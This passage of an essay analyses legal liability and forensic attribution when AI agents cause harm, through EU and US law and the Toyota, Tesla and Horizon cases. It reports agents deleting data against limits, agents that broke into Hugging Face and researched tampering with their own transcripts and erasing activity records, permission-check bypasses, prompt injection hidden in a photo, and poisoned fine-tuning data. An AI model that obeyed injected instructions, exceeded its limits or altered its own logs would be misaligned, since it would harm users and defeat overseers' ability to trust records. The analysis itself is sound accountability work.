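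The third situation is an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use, such as the recitals' example of an exploding glass bottle. This is close to the American malfunction doctrine. An agent that erases 40,000 photos when asked to remove duplicates seems to qualify, but only if the parties agree that this was the request. If the provider claims that the baker asked the agent to empty the drive, the malfunction is no longer obvious, and the baker again needs the transcript to show what the request was.

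Under one recital, a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. This may help later claimants more than the first claimant. Every copy of a model version has the same weights, so if one user proves that the version ignores limits on deletion, other users may not have to prove it again. The provider could reply that those users' agents had different instructions and tools, so they were not the same product.

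### Causation, and evidence that nobody can explain

The presumption for withheld evidence covers only the defect, so the baker still has to prove that the defect caused the loss. But under Article 10, courts also presume the causal link when the product is defective and the damage is "typically consistent with the defect in question". Courts are supposed to judge whether damage is typical mainly from similar cases, so public reports of agents deleting data have some legal value.

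This wording is hard to apply if the provider has withheld everything. The court then presumes that the agent was defective but does not know how, so it has no particular defect to compare the damage with. A sensible judge would probably infer the defect from the accident and treat the agent as one that deletes too readily, but the text does not require this.

The presumption for excessive difficulty covers cases in which the provider has disclosed the evidence but it still explains too little. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the baker faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them and shows that they are likely. The recitals mention machine learning and cases in which a claimant would have to explain "the inner workings of an AI system". The baker has to argue that the difficulties exist but does not have to prove them or explain how the model works.

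How much this helps depends on the country. German civil courts normally require the judge to be convinced, with no reasonable doubt left for practical purposes, so a baker whose claim is 60 per cent likely to be true would usually lose. If the standard falls to "likely", the same evidence may be enough. In Ireland, where claimants already need only show that something is more likely than not, the change may make no difference unless courts read "likely" as something less. Reed Smith found that the draft laws in Finland and Sweden set a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties". The Directive generally forbids national rules stricter or looser than its own, so somebody may challenge that wording.

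If a court presumes both defect and causation, the baker could win on an explanation that is probably false. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the agent was defective and, if it was, a 60 per cent chance that the defect caused the deletion. Each point is likely, but the chance that both are true is only 36 per cent. Ordinary civil trials have the same problem if the court tests each element separately. A court could avoid it by asking how likely the baker's account is as a whole.

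The provider can rebut all of these presumptions. In California, the presumption under res ipsa loquitur disappears once a defendant brings evidence of care. In a product liability claim, evidence of care is irrelevant, and the provider would have to show that the agent was safe enough or that something else caused the loss. If nobody can explain the model, the provider may be unable to show either. The Supreme Court of Canada's worry about strict liability has less force in product liability claims, where liability is already strict and a finding against the provider does not imply that it was careless.

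### "You misused it", then "someone interfered"

The provider first answers that the baker typed "get rid of all this" and then approved the agent's plan without reading it. The transcript supports this, but it also shows that the plan described the photos as duplicates when most were not.

Under EU law, reasonably foreseeable use includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Loose instructions and hurried approvals are about as predictable. A clause in the provider's terms forbidding unsupervised deletion would not by itself clear the provider, because safety is judged by what the public can reasonably expect, and no contract can exclude liability to the injured person. A warning that the agent makes mistakes cannot make a defective product safe either. The provider would have a complete defence only if the baker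 had knowingly told the agent to erase every photo, because an agent that carries out a clear and informed request is working properly.

The baker may still receive less because of the hurried approval. Under Article 13, a court may reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person, or someone for whom they are responsible, such as a child, was partly at fault for the damage. If the court put the baker's share at 20 per cent, the €3,000 would become €2,400. The provider might also argue that the baker was negligent in not keeping a back-up. The recitals give failure to install an update as an example of a claimant's negligence, but they do not address whether people must back up their personal photos.

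The provider then changes its defence and says that one of the photos, sent by a stranger, contained hidden text that told the agent to delete the archive. Even if this is true, it helps the provider much less than the first answer. Under the Directive, an outsider's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a stranger's photo arguably has such a weakness. The provider may therefore prove the baker's case by proving the interference, and would then have to pursue the stranger to recover what it paid.

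Interference defeats the claim if it was the whole cause. If a former partner who knew the password had logged in and ordered the deletion in serious, clear terms, the agent might not have been defective. The provider would need records that distinguish the partner's session from the baker's.

If the fault was instead in a tool, liability under European law depends on who controlled the part that failed. If the provider built in or approved the program that identifies duplicates, it is liable for that program's defects along with the program's maker. If the baker connected an unapproved tool, the provider is not automatically responsible for it, although a court can still consider whether the agent should have coped with a foreseeable false reading. Courts therefore often do not need to decide whether the failure was an accident or misalignment.

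### Which losses and products the Directive covers

Even a baker who wins may receive little compensation. The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It covers the €3,000 recovery bill. The unrecoverable photos probably have almost no market value, and national law decides whether the baker can be compensated for their sentimental value. German law generally limits compensation for non-financial losses to a short list of personal harms, which does not include grief over lost photos. If the bakery's website had used some of the photos, the Directive would not cover those, because it excludes data used even partly for work.

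A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault when the agent injures someone, but not when it causes only financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates still under its control. That exception removes most of the defence for an agent that runs on the provider's servers. The development risk defence is more useful, because it protects a manufacturer that can prove nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. As with Lior's question about foreseeability, much depends on how generally the court describes the defect. According to Reed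 Smith, Finland does not allow the defence at all, while Germany keeps it for most products.

The new rules apply to products put on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text said after 9 December, which would have left products launched that day covered by neither the old directive nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.) An older agent may come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially, because the law then treats it as a new product. Replacing the underlying model might count as a substantial change, but only if the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't cover the replacement and it increased the danger or changed the nature of the danger.

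Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law, and many will be late. By late summer, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, and had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

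Delay matters because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. If Spain had no new law, a baker in Madrid could not rely directly on Article 10 against the provider. Spanish judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allowed, and the baker might have a claim against the Spanish state. Nicolas (2026) observes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that even in Germany, courts still have to work out when a software error justifies compensation.

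### The law that might have helped the bakery

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let companies as well as individuals claim for any type of loss that national law compensates, so the bakery could have used it.

Its main presumption concerned the link that opaque models make hardest to prove, between a defendant's carelessness and the system's output. The court would have presumed this link if the claimant showed that the defendant broke a duty of care meant to prevent that kind of damage, that this breach probably influenced what the system did, and that the output caused the loss. For example, if the bakery could prove that the vendor had skipped a legally required test of deletion safeguards, it would not have had to trace that omission through the model to the events of that Friday.

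The proposal was narrower than its supporters sometimes suggest. The bakery would still have had to prove the breach. The court's power to order disclosure, and to presume a breach if the defendant refused, would have covered only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An office agent that keeps accounts would probably not have qualified. For other systems, a court would have presumed causation only if it thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

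The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement on the text. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the decision as part of a wider effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The argument resumed in an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a "big mistake", and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a new liability act to cover testing and development too. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

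Van Sparrentak identifies a real gap around testing. A manufacturer has a defence under the product rules if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, so an outsider harmed by an unreleased model during a test may have no product claim. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in summer 2026, but a company could not bring a product claim anyway. Kokalari's answer does not fill this gap, because the AI Act is mainly a safety law and gives victims no right to compensation, but the Act can help ensure that evidence exists.

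### What the AI Act requires companies to keep

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

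The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a lawsuit. Under the new product rules, a claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. A provider that deleted its logs after seven months might have complied with the AI Act and still have left the claimant with no logs to request.

Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider of a high-risk system must tell the national authority once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 for a death and 2 for a disruption of infrastructure. It must also investigate, and it must inform the authority before altering the system in any way that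 could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This last rule may be the most valuable for attribution, because a well-meant fix can destroy the version that caused the harm.

Most of this has yet to take effect. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports the Council's approval in June of a package that amended the Act. The logging and retention duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The reporting article formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the postponed rules include the ones that define high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect until those rules apply.

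Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. It may cover the model inside the baker's agent, but a lost photo archive is unlikely to count as a serious incident. Any report would go to the regulator, not the victim. Neither the photo agent nor the bakery's office agent is likely to be high-risk, so the Act's logging requirements probably wouldn't apply to them.

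### American discovery and lost evidence

In the United States, the bakery could ask for the transcript without the Directive. In a federal court, its complaint must state facts that make the claim plausible but does not need to attach evidence. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure then let the bakery request any relevant, non-privileged material proportionate to the needs of the case. It can question employees under oath and subpoena records from companies it has not sued, such as the supplier of the lookup tool. Courts protect trade secrets with confidentiality orders.

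Courts can apply these powers to very large sets of AI records. In the copyright litigation between news publishers and OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In November 2025 she ordered it to produce 20 million anonymised conversations, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The bakery would need far less, since one Friday's session and the vendor's tests might be enough.

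Discovery is of little use if the transcript has been deleted, and companies often delete logs on a schedule. Rule 37(e), in its present form since 2015, governs what a federal court can do about lost electronic evidence. The rule applies only if a party should have preserved the information because it was involved in a lawsuit or should have expected one, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace what was lost. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear how the evidence was lost.

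A judge may impose the severe sanctions only after finding that the party that lost the evidence intended to keep the other party from using it in the lawsuit. The judge may then presume that the evidence was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the party at fault. Negligence, even gross negligence, is not enough. Some federal courts had allowed an adverse inference for carelessness, but the drafters of the 2015 rule rejected that approach, partly because it pushed companies to keep far too much information for fear of a sanction.

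| What happened to the transcript | Under Directive 2024/2853 | In a US federal court |
|---|---|---|
| The company has it but defies an order to produce it | The court must presume a defect, which the company can rebut | The judge may treat the disputed facts as established, or even enter judgment |
| The company destroyed it to keep it out of the lawsuit | No express rule, so national law may decide | The judge may presume it was unfavourable, or decide the case |
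| The company carelessly lost it when it should have expected a lawsuit | No express rule, so national law may decide | The judge may only repair the harm |
| The company never recorded it | The court must presume a defect if a relevant safety law required logging | Rule 37(e) does not apply |

The European column has a gap because the rule covers only evidence that the defendant still has. A provider whose system erased the transcript before anyone asked for it can argue that it has not failed to disclose anything. The baker might then rely on a German doctrine on frustrated evidence, which can ease the claimant's burden of proof even when the evidence was lost through negligence, or argue that the missing transcript makes proof excessively difficult.

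Intent is hard to prove, but judges can infer it from conduct. In a 2023 ruling in an antitrust case over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found that the company had let employees decide whether to save internal chats, which were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. Google knew at the time that it had to preserve evidence. Donato concluded that it had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation, and the jury was later told that it could assume they were unfavourable to Google.

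What the bakery can prove could therefore depend on when it first writes to the vendor. Suppose the vendor deletes transcripts automatically after 30 days. If the bakery complains after six weeks, and the vendor had no earlier reason to expect a lawsuit, the court cannot impose any sanction under Rule 37(e). If the bakery writes in the first week and the vendor's lawyers forget to stop the deletion, the jury may hear about the mistake, but the judge cannot presume that the transcript would have shown the agent overriding its limit. The judge could presume that only if the vendor had allowed the deletion in order to keep the transcript from the bakery.

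## How courts chose between user error and machine fault

Even if the bakery obtains its transcript, the vendor may still blame the employee. Courts have decided similar disputes about older machines. Drivers claimed their cars had sped up or failed to stop, and people who ran post offices claimed a computer had recorded losses that never occurred. In each case, the company that made or provided the machine blamed the person using it and held most of the evidence.

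### Toyota: the pedal, the floor mat or the software

Starting in 2009, Toyota recalled millions of cars after reports that they had accelerated without warning. According to the NZ Herald, the company blamed drivers, stuck accelerators or floor mats that trapped the pedal. Drivers who press the wrong pedal often believe that the brakes have failed, so their testimony cannot settle whether they or the car were at fault. Many of the injured suspected the electronic throttle. In these cars, software reads the pedal's position and sets how far the throttle opens, instead of a cable connecting the pedal to the engine.

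The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, read the crash recorders of 58 cars and found no sign of braking in 35. That points to driver error, although a recorder stores only what the car's electronics registered, which may differ from what the driver did. At NHTSA's request, NASA engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code and reported in February 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous incidents. The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, announced that there was no electronic cause, but NASA had said that its failure to find one did not prove that none existed. A contributor to *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, later reminded a colleague of this.

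The software theory reached a jury in 2013. In September 2007, Jean Bookout, aged 76, was leaving an Oklahoma highway when her 2005 Camry sped down the exit ramp and crashed, seriously injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. According to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013), Toyota said that Bookout had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, and the car had no black box to show which pedal she had used. One tyre had left a skid mark about 150 feet long, which suggested that she had pulled the parking brake, but a driver who had confused the pedals might also do that.

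Her lawyers relied on Michael Barr, one of a dozen engineers whom a court had allowed to examine the software. Barr spent about 2,000 hours on the code over 15 months and wrote an 800-page report. He explained that the engine computer divided its work into tasks, and that a single task controlled the throttle and ran several of the checks that should have caught a throttle fault. One changed bit in the computer's memory could stop that task, which would disable those checks and could leave the throttle open.

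Tests on real cars supported this. In one, engineers stopped the task while a Camry was driving with its cruise control set to 68 miles an hour. The car accelerated past 90, and no failsafe intervened for 30 seconds. If the driver was already pressing the brake when the task stopped, the throttle closed only after the driver released the brake completely, which a frightened driver is very unlikely to do.

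Barr showed that this could happen and that Toyota's safeguards would miss it, but he could not show that it had happened in Bookout's car, because restarting the computer wipes its memory. He also testified that Toyota had wrongly told NASA that the computer's memory could correct such errors, which weakened the 2011 findings. The mailing list contributor thought that the car did have a recorder but that the suspect task wrote its entries, in which case a record showing no braking would have proved very little.

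The jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. As Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reported, Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Because of the settlement, no appeal court reviewed the software evidence.

Two weeks earlier, a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota over the death of Noriko Uno in a 2006 Camry and found another driver liable for $10 million, according to *Landmark Trial for Toyota Concludes* (2013), by the defence law firm Bowman and Brooke. Uno's family had argued that the car needed a system to cut the throttle when the driver brakes, not that its software had failed. Barr wrote in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) that the Oklahoma jury was the first to hear any opinion about software defects. Earlier cases had settled, used another theory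 or predated the experts' access to the code. Barr was a witness for one side, and the two crashes differed in other ways, so the contrast only suggests that the software testimony affected the verdict.

In the same month, Judge James Selna, a federal judge in California, let a design defect claim go to trial even though the experts could not identify the precise bug in the car's software. Ida Starr St. John had crashed another 2005 Camry in April 2009 and had testified that the brakes did not stop it. Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013) describes rival experts on her medical condition, the brakes, corrosion in the throttle and the software. Selna reasoned that a jury that believed St. John and her experts could infer that the car was defective, which is close to the malfunction doctrine. He decided only that a jury could hear the claim, and Toyota moved to settle the remaining lawsuits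 before one did.

### Tesla: a distracted driver and a missing file

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

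Tesla blamed driver error rather than the car's design, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. It had a good argument, since the driver, McGee, had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. He accepted that he had been careless and settled separately. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had also contributed to the crash by letting Autopilot run on an unsuitable road, doing too little to keep drivers attentive and overselling the system.

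The two sides fought for years over the crash data. Within minutes of the collision, the car had sent Tesla a file of video and sensor readings and deleted its own copy. When the police took the car's computer to a Tesla service centre, a technician said the data were corrupted. Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find the file. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who recovered enough from the computer to show that the car had uploaded the file, and Tesla then found it on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had mishandled the data but had not hidden them. If the file had stayed missing, the court could have imposed the harshest sanctions only with proof that Tesla meant to hide it.

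The recovered records showed that Autopilot was steering, that Tesla's map data marked the area as one where Autopilot use should be restricted, and that the car had not given an urgent warning to take over. McGee could not have provided this information because he was looking for his phone.

In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Jurors do not publish reasons, so nobody can say how much the recovered data, or Tesla's handling of it, affected the result.

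Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and summarises a brief against any duty to fit "non-standard automotive features". Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three state attorneys general also want the judgment reversed, or at least the punitive award cut to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the punitive award, to about $128 million, only if the court applied it to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, because three times the full $129 million is far more than the jury awarded.

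### Horizon: when the law presumes that the computer is right

Around 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, soon found that Horizon showed more cash than they had in the till. The Post Office generally blamed theft or careless bookkeeping. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 sub-postmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. In most of these cases the Post Office, the supposed victim, was also the investigator and prosecutor.

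English law had recently made such cases easier to bring. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on computer evidence had to prove that the computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on replacing this rule with a presumption that computers work properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office's criminal law division responded to the consultation, according to Computer Weekly. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the presumption took its place.

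In theory the presumption is easy to displace. The Expert Witness Institute explains that once the defence shows that the software may not have been working, the prosecution has to prove that it was. But a sub-postmaster saw only a figure on a screen, and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults in its files. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had an expert at her trial in 2010 but was still convicted of stealing about £74,000 and sent to prison. The prosecution had not disclosed a bug that Fujitsu had found in Horizon shortly before the trial.

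The presumption that computers are reliable may not be solely to blame. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. The burden of proof could also shift in other ways. When the Post Office sued Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £26,000, the judge held in 2007 that Castleton had to prove the accounts wrong because he had signed them. Castleton, who had no lawyer, lost. The seller of an AI agent could try to shift the burden to users in a similar way by making them click to approve each piece of work.

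The evidence came out when 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser examined tickets for individual incidents and Fujitsu's Known Error Log, in which engineers described faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office had at first resisted disclosing the log, calling it irrelevant. Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. He found that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls, and that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not "remotely robust".

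A software fault can easily look like user error. In 2015 an operator at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland tried to record £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, so the operator kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the cash four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. An auditor who saw only that branch's accounts might well have blamed the operator. Fujitsu found 112 such incidents since 2010 in its records.

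Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. In the older version of Horizon, they could insert transactions that appeared to come from the branch, so even its record of who had made a transaction was unreliable.

The Post Office's expert argued statistically that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses, because Horizon handled so many accounts and each bug affected so few. Fraser rejected the calculation. A low overall bug rate is also misleading because the Post Office investigated branches with shortfalls, which included nearly all those where the software had failed badly. Suppose 10,000 branches produce 120,000 monthly accounts a year and bugs create false shortfalls in one in a thousand, or 120. If theft causes another 40 shortfalls, three-quarters of all shortfalls are false, even though the system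 is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating the shortfalls Horizon reported as real losses and leaving defendants to show otherwise. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

The presumption remains in force. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in January 2025, but DIGIT reported that the government blamed the Post Office cases on a deliberate failure to investigate and disclose evidence. A new presumption would not stop a party from misleading the court, but a prosecutor who had to prove that Horizon worked would have found it harder to leave the error log unread. The BCS, the professional body for computing, called the presumption increasingly unfit for purpose, while Computer Weekly reported that Fraser saw no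 simple replacement.

In March 2026 the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. Her amendment would have required courts to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable before admitting it, if someone had reasonably challenged it. The Conservative peer James Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, noted that France, Germany and India are stricter than England and that their criminal courts still function. He had the impression that the minister would rather change the rules of criminal procedure than the statute, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. The crossbench peer Beeban Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make a case without access to the system, and changing the presumption would not by itself solve that problem.

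The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee has moved cautiously. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* mention "potentially severe consequences" if somebody had to establish in every case that a computer was working correctly. The worry is reasonable, since almost every prosecution now includes phone records or camera footage. The committee approved draft changes on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers, but the amendments it made in June, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, left the part on hearsay unchanged. Arbuthnot had also asked for changes to the civil rules, which would matter more to someone in the bakery's position.

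### When there is no line of code to blame

A trained model has no equivalent of the throttle task that Barr found, and an engineer could read its weights for 2,000 hours without learning why it deleted the bakery's records. This may matter less in court than it seems. Bookout won although nobody could prove that the fault had occurred in her car, Selna did not require St. John to name the bug, and the Tesla jury did not have to decide why the software had failed to brake. The Tesla case is the closest of the three to a dispute about an AI agent, because Autopilot relied on neural networks to interpret its camera images. The plaintiffs won that case by attacking people's decisions, such as where to let the system run and how to monitor the driver. The bakery could similarly attack the missing confirmation step.

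Barr's method is harder to apply to a model. He found a mechanism in the code, and engineers then triggered it in a car and watched the result. The bakery's expert would probably have to start from the model's behaviour and show that the same version overrides approval rules in similar conditions. That could establish that the model was capable of the fault, as the Camry tests did for the car, but not that the same thing happened on that Friday. Toyota's lawyers could also argue that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal, which would have left no trace. An agent's vendor would find it harder to blame the user, because the transcript contains the employee's instructions. If the employee asked only for routine housekeeping, the vendor cannot easily claim that the employee told the agent to erase everything.

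The bakery should probably also ask for the developer's counterparts to the Known Error Log, which are its test results, incident reports and complaints from other customers using the same version. A sub-postmaster with one unexplained shortfall looked like a thief or a poor bookkeeper, but 112 similar incidents pointed to a bug. AI companies have already begun to blame their users, as OpenAI did when it pleaded misuse in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and a pattern across many users makes that defence harder to sustain. Such a pattern is still weaker evidence than the Horizon log, because Fujitsu's engineers had often diagnosed the fault they were describing, whereas fifty complaints about an agent that deletes files may come from fifty different combinations of instructions, tools and permissions.

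The presumption that computers work properly is also hard to apply to an AI model. Horizon was supposed to add up the cash, so a court could at least say what working properly meant. An agent that deletes files after reading a rule against it may be running exactly as its weights determine, with no malfunction in the ordinary sense. The Expert Witness Institute reports that the Ministry of Justice wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records.

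An agent's transcript contains both entries recorded by other systems and text generated by the model. If the storage system recorded the delete command and its time, a court might reasonably accept that entry unless someone gives a reason to doubt it. If the agent also wrote "the client's account is closed", that sentence is model output and might be true, mistaken or invented. The court should look for the lookup tool's own record of what it returned. It should also ask who could write to that record. Fujitsu's staff could insert entries into a Post Office branch's accounts, and an agent with broad permissions might be able to alter its own logs.

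## Logs and other records of who acted and on whose instructions

Suppose a court makes the vendor hand over everything it holds about that Friday. The bakery's expert would probably test misuse first, because the employee's request should be in the transcript.

Six kinds of record help test that explanation and its rivals. Account records show whose login started the session. The prompts include the system prompt (standing instructions that the vendor gives the model before anyone types) and the employee's request. Retrieved content is whatever the agent read while it worked, such as emails and web pages. Tool calls show what the agent did and what each tool returned, while permissions show what it could do. The model version identifies the weights that ran.

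An outsider may hide instructions in content the agent retrieves, as with the stranger's photo. This attack is called prompt injection. It is also misuse, but the table lists it separately because the user is innocent.

| Record | Misuse by the user | Injected instructions | Faulty setting | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | A user with a motive, a false identity or a stolen login | An ordinary user | An ordinary user | An ordinary user |
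| System and user prompts | A harmful request, perhaps with a cover story | A harmless request | A harmless request, or a vague or mistaken system prompt | A harmless request and a clear limit |
| Retrieved content | Nothing that explains the harm | A hidden command | False or outdated information | Accurate information, no hidden command |
| Tool calls and results | Calls that carry out the request | Harmful calls after the agent reads the command | An error or false result before the harmful call | Correct results, then a harmful call nobody requested |
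| Permissions | Access that the user abused | More access than the task needed | A missing limit or confirmation step | A limit that the agent ignored or evaded |
| Model version | Usually little help | A version known to obey hidden commands | The same version works properly with other tools | Similar failures by the same version elsewhere |

An account record shows which login was used, but in a small firm several people may share one. Prompts can also mislead, because a malicious user may invent a respectable reason for a request or split it into harmless-looking parts. Some agents keep notes between sessions, so an instruction typed on Wednesday could affect what happens on Friday. The expert should therefore ask for the agent's stored memory as well as the transcript.

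The lookup tool's result is the most useful record for distinguishing a faulty tool from misalignment. A false "closed" would suggest that the tool was at fault, and a correct "active" would rule that explanation out. Permissions are less useful here because excessive access makes almost any failure worse. In one of the incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid examined, an Anthropic employee's agent started other agents with old instructions that bypassed permission checks, and one of them deleted other jobs, probably unintentionally. The bypass explains how that agent was able to delete the jobs, but Lemieux and Abouzeid had low confidence in any explanation of why it did so.

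An agent may alter its own logs. During the Hugging Face intrusion, agents researched how to tamper with their own transcripts, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). Smalley (2026) reported in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that investigators at Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, found signs that OpenAI agents had tried to erase records of their activity on other websites. A log on a separate server that the agent could not write to is therefore better evidence than the agent's own account of the session.

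### Three levels of access

Few investigators can see all six kinds of record. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. White-box access covers the model's weights, its training data and the records of how the developer built it. Grey-box access covers the system around the model, including its prompts, logs, tool calls and document store, but not the weights. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and timing.

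In the bakery's case, the developer has white-box access and the vendor has grey-box access. The accounting firm knows what its employee typed and can see what the agent did, so it has roughly black-box access unless it kept its own logs. The bakery has even less access because it never used the agent.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented case. A financial advisory firm uses another company's agent. Over several weeks the agent steers clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have poisoned the examples used to fine-tune the model (train it further for a task) or corrupted a document the agent consulted. The cause could also be an injected instruction, a model update or a weakness in the checks on transactions.

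The provider has white-box access and uses training-data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which training examples influenced an output. The provider traces the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade this finding as high confidence.

The advisory firm uses its grey-box access to compare prompts, documents and tool calls. It finds that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the transaction checks ran as configured. This supports a medium-confidence finding but does not clear the firm, because the checks still let an unauthorised transaction through. Their configuration may have been too weak.

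A regulator with black-box access studies the outputs through a surrogate, a model built to imitate the original. The regulator can show that the harmful advice was systematic, but not whether it came from the model or from something the model read. By then the provider has also updated the model, and the regulator has low confidence in its conclusion.

The three grades are plausible, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun assigned them to a case they made up, and they say nobody has yet tested their procedure on a body of real investigations. They also warn that training-data attribution gives indications rather than automatic proof. A court would also have reason for caution because the investigator with the best access is often a likely defendant. In the example, the provider's finding is easier to believe because the provider implicates its own training data. If it had blamed the advisory firm's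 documents instead, the firm would want an outsider to repeat the analysis.

Poisoned training data combines misuse with misalignment, since somebody planted the examples deliberately and the model then learned from them.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers copy the memory before the disks, because the memory disappears first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems. They would first collect the memory of the chips that run the model, because the next request may overwrite it. They would then collect the context window (the full text given to the model, including retrieved documents), network traffic and tool calls in transit, and the host computer's working memory. Unless something was recording them, all of these would probably be gone before the baker noticed any files were missing.

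Logs come next in the order from least to most stable, followed by the agent's document store, and then the saved traces of its actions and its stored memory. All of these can survive for months, but companies delete logs and update documents. The model's weights are more stable, and the training data and its history are the most stable. A company's practices can change this order. For example, logs that a vendor keeps for 30 days will outlast a document store that it rebuilds every night.

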